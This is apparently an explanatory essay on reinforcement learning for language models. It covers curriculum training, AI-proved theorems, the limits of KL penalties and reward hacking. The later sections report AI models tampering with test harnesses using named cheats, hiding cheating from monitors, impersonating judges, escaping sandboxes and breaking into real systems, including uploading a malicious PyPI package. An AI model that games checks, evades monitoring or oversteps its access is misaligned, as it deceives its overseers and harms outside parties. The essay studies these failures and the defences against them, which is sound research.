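Longer training doesn't help with a problem if every attempt fails. One solution is to show the model how to begin. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempt each training problem 256 times to find the limits of their ability. For each model, they chose ten problems it solved only after many attempts and ten that were just too hard for it, and trained it on solutions written by a teacher model. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

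Reinforcement learning with the curriculum raised average pass@256 on competition mathematics by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without it lowered the average by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 others that the base models had solved.

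The average for ordinary reinforcement learning combined very different results. With a Llama model, pass@256 on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. With Qwen3-8B, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger rise than with the curriculum. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common but not inevitable, even with the standard method.

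Cai and colleagues' success doesn't show that reinforcement learning found the new solutions by itself, because the model first imitated a teacher. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues separate the two influences better in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a model to program in Q, a language used in finance that has little public code. At the start of training, half of the prompts included two solved examples. They gradually reduced that share to zero and tested the trained model without examples.

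| Method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, no examples | 0.0% |
| Examples in the prompt only | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with examples early on | 26.3% |

The examples alone were almost useless, and reinforcement learning alone achieved little. Combining them worked much better, probably because the examples led to the first successes, which training could then reinforce. Human or teacher examples may matter most when a model would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

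Search can also produce a model's first success on a problem. In the 20-step proof above, suppose a program checks every step and the model retries each one it gets wrong. At a 50% success rate per step, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total, instead of about a million attempts at the whole proof. Training on the finished proof could then make the model more likely to find similar proofs directly, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. This kind of search is harder when nobody can check a step until the whole task is done.

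*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one pretrained language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. The task can then be to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from example inputs and outputs. Before adding a task, the system checks that the program runs, is safe and always gives the same result. This is close to self-play because the tasks can become harder as the model gets better at solving them.

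The system starts from a pretrained model, so it depends on human text just as DeepSeek-R1-Zero does, despite the words "Zero Data" in the paper's full title. Running a program can confirm that an answer is right, but not that the task teaches anything useful outside programming. A model might keep inventing puzzles that resemble those it can already solve.

### The theorems of 2026

The pass@k experiments used small models and problems with known answers. The largest AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the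 Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Many mathematicians had considered it the most important open problem in their field.

If reinforcement learning led AI systems to ideas foreign to people, mathematicians might notice them in such proofs. Some of the arguments are recognisable. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for several related fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that they had extended a promising approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the existing flow amplifies each one until it dominates. Earlier versions needed an irregular outside force, whereas the new proofs work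 with a smooth one. Tao (2026) explained the strategy in a few sentences after Buckmaster had described it to him by phone, although Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks making the AI's arguments presentable.

The Riemann proof is much harder to follow. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it a day later. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof came with no explanation in ordinary language, and that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

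A proof can be hard to understand without containing any unfamiliar ideas, since sixty thousand pages of ordinary steps would defeat most readers. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March Tao expected a proof to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. Mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in Claude's proof. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person could. That assessment may change, since probably few people have understood much of the proof yet.

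A proof can rely heavily on AI and still be readable by people. Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists that month's results, starting with the ones mathematicians have digested best. The first is a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it in human-readable form with heavy help from AI, and a version in Lean confirms it.

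In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Commentators saw the point of move 37 within the same game, but understanding the Riemann proof may take years. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something people can't understand shouldn't count as a proof, because a proof should give insight. The theorem is true either way, but their objection identifies a gap in this kind of training, which rewards an argument for being correct even if nobody can learn from it.

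### How much of this came from reinforcement learning?

These theorems show that AI systems trained first on human text can go well beyond what people have worked out. It is much less clear that reinforcement learning is the reason. The systems had also learned an enormous amount of human mathematics in pretraining, and they could make many attempts. People contributed by choosing the problems and sometimes the approach. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, though by his account Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

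A direct test would give the base model the same proof checker and the same amount of computing. If the base model still couldn't find the proofs, they would be due to reinforcement learning. Without that comparison, the proofs can't settle the dispute over pass@k, because they could have come from a model that learned new ways of reasoning or from one that became reliable enough to combine thousands of familiar steps.

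Reinforcement learning probably mattered a good deal. Lean can check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but not whether it leads towards the theorem, so the system still has to choose which steps to try. A model that had practised on many checked problems would probably choose better than one that had only learned to predict text. This is an inference from how the systems work, and nobody has measured it on these theorems.

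Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check a formal proof with little compute and without error. Research on AI itself is often harder to check, and AI systems have been less successful in that field.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two case studies, attributes much of the apparent progress in automating research to tests where success is easy to verify. Results on Epoch AI's task are harder to dismiss or explain that way, since the researchers could measure how well each new method worked. The models still had to decide what was worth trying, with far fewer attempts than a proof checker allows. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

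## Does a penalty for straying from human behaviour hold?

One common compromise lets a model learn from rewards but penalises it for moving away from its base model, which learned from human text. A similar penalty helped simulated drivers avoid crashing when they drove among recorded human drivers. But a capable language model can behave nothing like a person and still receive only a small penalty. Several developers of reasoning models have also dropped the penalty because it holds back the abilities they want.

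### What the penalty charges for

With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is the base model and β sets the price of distance. In a single situation, the distance is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

summed over all possible actions a. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Over a long output, the expected costs of the successive tokens add up.

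Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.001 to leaving a reply blank. The penalty for a policy that always leaves it blank is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. But the base model predicts each reply from the earlier ones, so after several blanks it gives another blank a much higher probability. If that probability reaches 99%, each further blank adds only 0.01 nats, and a hundred add about one nat in total. With a penalty weight of β = 0.04, a value researchers have used, the first blank reply lowers the reward by 0.28 points. If each blank reply earns 0.01 points more than a normal one, the extra reward outweighs the penalty after about 30 replies.

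KL is still better than some simpler measures. Total variation distance counts only how much probability has moved. If an agent adds ten percentage points to the probability of one action, that distance is 0.1 whether the base model gave the action a probability of 50% or one in a billion. The KL distance is 0.02 nats in the first case and 1.75 in the second. If the base model gave the action zero probability, any chance of taking it makes the KL distance infinite, so an agent with a finite KL budget can never take it.

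The penalty also influences which successful answers a model learns to give. When the reward is either 1 or 0, many different policies can earn the maximum, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the penalty selects one of them. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original proportions. The table shows the effect on cheating when β = 0.1.

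| Answer | Base model | Best policy if honest and cheating answers both earn 1 | Best policy if honest answers earn 0.5 and cheating earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 10% | 99.0% | 39.3% |
| Cheats the checker | 0.1% | 1.0% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | 89.9% | 0.04% | 2.4% |

In this example, the penalty keeps cheating rare as long as it earns no more reward than honest work. When cheating earns twice as much reward, it becomes the most common answer, although the base model cheated only once in a thousand attempts.

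### Close to the model, far from the people

Developers want a model to stay close to human behaviour, but they can only measure its distance from another model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show how much the two distances can differ.

If people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, the distance from the people to the imitator, KL(people ‖ imitator), is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero distance from it but infinite distance from the people, because the agent sometimes does something they never do. Ordinary distances can't behave like this, since two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

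Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, but the imitator can still give a little probability to things people never do. Reinforcement learning can then find those things and make them more likely.

### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues proved that the problem remains even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator, ξ, assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the human data. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler programs count for more, and ξ updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrives.

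The theorem concerns an agent that meets an event E for the first time, after a history h. Let U be the utility function the agent maximises, such as its total reward, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. For any value v below the best the agent could expect to achieve, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

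when KL is also measured in bits, each worth about 0.69 nats. The constant d covers the code for planning. The last term is the length of a program for one number, v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history.

The proof builds this policy into the imitator's own uncertainty:

1. Take any program that explains the human data.
2. Add an instruction to maximise U once E has happened, and otherwise to carry on as before. This makes the program longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the formula.
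3. The new program's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Because E has never happened before, both programs have predicted the data equally well. The human data therefore can't have changed their relative weights.
5. When E happens, the imitator gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent that adopts it pays at most Δ bits for everything it does from then on.

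If Δ is 100 bits, for example, the agent's total penalty is at most 69 nats, or an average of 0.00007 nats per token over the next million tokens.

The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how decent the people in the data were. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent could also imitate people faithfully until something new happened, and then have its whole budget for departing from human behaviour left to use when it switched.

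The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and a tight enough budget could exclude it. The policy is also dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which is a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier work arguing that the surest way for a very capable agent to keep its reward high is to take control of the reward and prevent people from interfering.

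### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test parts of the argument on a real network, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open base model, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was this rating. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens across both sides.

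The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty on each token, but they couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

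With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the rating program gave each one a neutral 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which Mixtral gave further empty replies a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy but couldn't keep it up as consistently.

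Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts from the trained teachers and from Mixtral playing the teacher without any further training.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

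The researchers then retrained the teachers on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. A smaller budget per token might have been expected to make the teachers more human, so developers who track only the average distance per token could miss a change like this.

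A budget of 10 nats lets a model adopt a pattern that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher's behaviour was much further from people's than from Mixtral's. But they didn't count such conversations in the training data, and web text may well include broken transcripts with blank lines where someone should be speaking.

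The experiment confirms that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour while incurring only a one-off penalty. It doesn't test the theory's claim that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, since silence would have been simple whether or not it earned a high reward. The outcome was also bad but fixable, because any designer would notice a silent teacher and change the reward. In the theorem's most worrying case, the agent is capable enough to prevent that.

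### Uncertain and overconfident imitators

The theorem relies on an imitator that stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks are often overconfident there. Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied networks trained to imitate experts at simulated walking and hand movements in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022). In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks' predictions became extremely narrow, as if only one movement were possible.

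This makes the penalty far too strong. If the agent and the imitator choose movements from bell curves with the same spread σ and with averages μ and μ₀, the distance between them is

(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ²

With averages half a unit apart, the distance is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.5, but 50 nats when σ is 0.05. The penalty therefore held agents most tightly to the imitator where the imitator had the least data, and learning became slow and unstable. Agents learned much better when Rudner and colleagues used imitators whose uncertainty increased farther from the demonstrations.

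The realistic uncertainty that helped those robots learn could make the safety problem worse. An imitator with realistic uncertainty gives the agent more freedom in new situations, and the theorem relies on that freedom. An overconfident imitator gives the agent less freedom but ties it to a guess about what a person would do. Neither is a reliable guard when the situation is unlike anything in the human data.

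A commenter in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, suspects that the penalty mostly keeps a language model's sentences natural and barely affects its long-term plans. The model might write well-written paragraphs that lead smoothly to a blatant reward hack. The arithmetic supports this. If the base model would choose a certain plan once in a thousand times, always choosing it gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, however long the plan is, provided that the model carries it out as the base model would.

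A LessWrong commenter responding to Cohen and colleagues compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which differ slightly from ordinary ones but fool an image classifier. The commenter wondered whether a penalty could check that an output looks normal when summarised, as well as token by token. A summary of the silent conversations would look odd, but the idea needs testing.

### An imitator that asks for help

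Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with one that asks a person when it is unsure. The design comes from their paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps many models of the human it is copying, and considers a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely, including itself. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

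Suppose two models remain. One predicts a 70% chance that the human would answer an email and a 30% chance that the human would ignore it. The other predicts 20% and 80%. The imitator answers the email 20% of the time, ignores it 30% of the time, and asks the human the other 50% of the time. If either model gave an action no chance, the imitator would never take that action on its own.

As long as the correct model of the human is among those taken seriously, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. It follows that

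KL(π ‖ human) ≤ KL(π ‖ cautious imitator)

for every policy π. A budget that keeps an agent close to this imitator therefore keeps it at least as close to the human, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. The correct model stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times that model's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million, being 99% sure requires an α below one in 100 million.

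The imitator was tested by itself in a small simulation, where it chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. A client would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those.

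The mathematical guarantee about asking is much weaker than this result. The probabilities of asking, each cubed and added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's starting weight. The simulation had 17 actions, about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the total for 32,768 steps could never exceed 32,768. The formula does show that asking must eventually become rare, but not that it will do so soon enough to be useful.

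The design also needs far more computation than anyone can supply, because it has to compare every plausible model of the human. Nobody has a practical approximation that keeps the guarantee. Training several networks and comparing their predictions might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The candidates must include the correct model of the human, which is unrealistic for a real person.

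Even a penalty that worked perfectly would limit an AI's ability. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance that is "decently superhuman" but not the best possible. A critic on LessWrong objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another commenter pointed out that a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. Asking a person for help would be of little use in such cases, because someone who doesn't know how to cure malaria can't choose the next step either. The penalty would be much less limiting in work that people already know how to do, such as handling a company's email.

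### Choosing among the best human-like actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simpler way to limit an agent, called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best fraction q of them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Choosing from the top 1% therefore raises the expected harm at most a hundredfold and keeps the KL distance within ln(100), or 4.6 nats. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The protection weakens with repetition, because ten choices from the top 10% could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. It also depends on where the distribution comes from. If a learned imitator assigns a probability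 of one in a thousand to a harmful action that no person would take, that action could make up a tenth of its top 1%. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expects limits of this kind to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models used a KL penalty, but many recent training methods leave it out. The penalty was standard in earlier work, including OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the original version of GRPO also included one, and popular training software still does by default.

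*DAPO* (2025), an open method for training reasoning models, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 without it and called this common practice. They report that training remained stable and that the model did not over-optimise its reward. DeepSeek has kept the penalty but adjusts its strength by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

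In experiments in *APO* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, a model trained without the penalty learned reasoning faster and did better at it for most of its training. Later its performance began to fall, while the model with the penalty kept improving. The penalised model also did consistently better on general tests, so the penalty seems to have protected abilities that the reward didn't measure. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a strong penalty delayed the collapse of training in mathematics but gave much lower accuracy, because it kept the model too close to its base.

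Some penalties that remain have nothing to do with human behaviour. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term failed when rewards were rare, and its errors grew as training went on. But the model in those experiments started from scratch, and the penalty measured its distance from a recent version of itself. This kind of penalty steadies each update without tying the model to a human starting point, so small changes can still add up. Even if each update could raise an action's probability by at most 20%, 38 updates could take it from one in a thousand to near certainty.

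Most of these methods come from open models, and the largest companies may train theirs differently. The case for dropping the penalty is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a solution no human would write does little harm. The case is much weaker for an agent that can send emails and spend money, because a check on the final result may miss harm done along the way.

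## Do the failures of today's models come from reinforcement learning?

Some failures of today's models do come from reinforcement learning. When cheating is enough to pass a coding task, reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat, and in several experiments the cheating models went on to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning. But models have picked up similar faults from supervised examples and even from documents, without any reward, and reinforcement learning with better rewards has made some models safer. There is strong evidence that faulty rewards cause failures, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning in general does.

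### Cheating on coding tasks

The reward for a coding task usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests, so a model can earn it by tampering with the tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They used Anthropic's own models and training environments (the tasks and the programs that score them), so it was unclear whether the result held elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

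The model first has to learn that the cheats exist. In one version of the experiment, researchers describe three cheats in its instructions and ask it not to use them. In the other, they train it beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that describe the cheats. One cheat makes every comparison return "equal", so any answer matches the expected one. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests check anything. The third rewrites the test report so that every test counts as passed.

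The model then practises on hard programming problems whose tests can be passed using any of the three cheats. Passing the tests earns four times as much reward as laying out the reasoning in the required format. Afterwards, the researchers give the model six tests for misbehaviour unrelated to passing coding tests, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. As a control, they put the same models through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled.

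When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty. When only the documents described them, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table gives results for some of the worst-behaved models.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Misbehaviour, average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
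|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |

Most models that learned from the instructions framed colleagues and disrupted monitoring more often than the controls did. However, the highest average came mostly from a single test, and the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, barely changed. Of the models that learned from the documents, Olmo 32B became clearly worse than its control. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its control also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, even though that control had no opportunity to use the cheats.

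*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, found a similar pattern in a stronger model. A version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning became more deceptive about tools as training went on, while a version that didn't learn to cheat became less deceptive. Both versions were learning from rewards, so reinforcement learning by itself can't explain the increase in deception.

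### Training on faulty tasks

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later test of faulty environments on a much larger model. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then put the model in simulated situations, some based on that summer's security incidents.

The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed system meant to contain it, and attacked simulated computers belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the same cybersecurity simulations, the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly.

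This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can cause serious misbehaviour, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself. But the researchers chose all 80 environments because they were open to cheating, whereas developers try to keep such environments out of normal training. And because another language model made up the results of every action, the experiment can't show exactly what would happen on a real network.

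Faulty environments do get into normal training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

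The notes to the reviewer show a model responding to its grader as well as to the task. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking when the model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Human text contains this habit too, since people think about their examiners, but it is close to what Byrnes predicts, because a model that is trying to get a good grade has a reason to cheat whenever the grader won't notice.

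### Reasoning that leaves out the cheating

Developers can catch cheating by reading a reasoning model's written thoughts. Models learn from human text to explain how they reached a conclusion, but a reward that depends only on the result does nothing to keep the explanation truthful or even readable. In one harmless example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning.

A reward that depends on the written reasoning can do more damage. Suppose a model gets one point for passing the tests and loses one if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a problem it can't solve honestly, an honest attempt scores 0. An attempt that cheats and mentions the shortcut also scores 0, but one that cheats without mentioning it scores 1. If the model makes one attempt of each kind, the average is 0.33, and only the attempt that hides the shortcut scores above it. Training therefore makes hidden cheating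 more common, although the designers added the penalty to discourage cheating.

Google found this effect in a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

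If those features are a fair measure of cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. So the penalty probably made the model stop mentioning them in the first run, and reinforcement learning without the penalty did not have that effect, at least in a run of that size. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is hard to follow perfectly. Anthropic discovered that several configuration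 mistakes had caused some of its own runs to train on written reasoning too.

Keeping rewards away from the reasoning may not be enough, because a KL penalty can have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B with and without one. Without it, the model usually discussed the cheat in its reasoning before using it. With a penalty weight of 0.02, it more often cheated while its human-looking reasoning falsely described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the starting model would have written an honest-looking solution, so the penalty kept the reasoning close to that solution while the reward changed the answer.

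The models trained with the KL penalty misbehaved less in other situations. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't reason about the cheat may simply have memorised it, which would teach it less about how to behave elsewhere. If so, a developer could have to choose between a model that cheats openly and misbehaves more widely and one whose misbehaviour is narrower but harder to detect.

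### Removing what the monitor catches

Penalising the cheating itself, instead of the reasoning, can also fail, because monitors make mistakes and a model can learn to cheat in whatever way its monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor that works well early in training may therefore be useless later. Models have learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, and to trick judges by impersonating them.

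Their alternative, called GRAFT, lets the model learn from attempts that the monitor flags, but confines that learning to a set of extra parameters, which the developers delete at the end of training. A flag never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by evading the monitor. Deleting the extra parameters can also remove cheating that the monitor missed, perhaps because training had already stored a general tendency to cheat in them.

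*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that GRAFT reduced or stopped cheating in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters while preserving their improvement on the intended tasks. In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to copy the work of leading models, which included cheating, and it did not learn to cheat. However, the monitors were simple, and nobody has shown that the method works when training a leading model.

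Developers can also repair faulty training environments, as Anthropic did during its freeze, or use inoculation prompting, which tells the model that cheating is allowed in a particular exercise. Anthropic found that environments designed to train good conduct can substantially reduce cheating and reward-seeking.

### The break-ins of 2026

Four Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Each had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic's September assessment identified two faults, which the company calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

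Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

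Mythos 5 wrote throughout the run that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

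Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most replays.

This behaviour doesn't reveal where the models learned it. It looks like what critics of reinforcement learning fear, a system that pursues a result and treats everything else as an obstacle, but people also get absorbed in a task and reason their way past inconvenient facts. The models also kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals, cooperation between copies or attempts to hide evidence.

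Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments that train good conduct reduced it. In August, before finishing this investigation, the company had suggested that faulty environments at least partly caused the incidents. The later findings don't rule that out, because the search focused on biased reasoning, and a model could have learned recklessness separately. For now, the incidents show how much harm such faults can do, but they are weak evidence about which stage of training produced them.

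In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to tell how often they would do the same on a real network.

### Faults that models learn by imitation

Cheating can spread to other behaviour without any reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues (2025) used only supervised examples in their experiment with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same kind of experiment, which trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial solutions that cheated by altering the tests, skipping them or writing the expected answers directly into the code. Imitating these solutions was enough to cause some wider misbehaviour.

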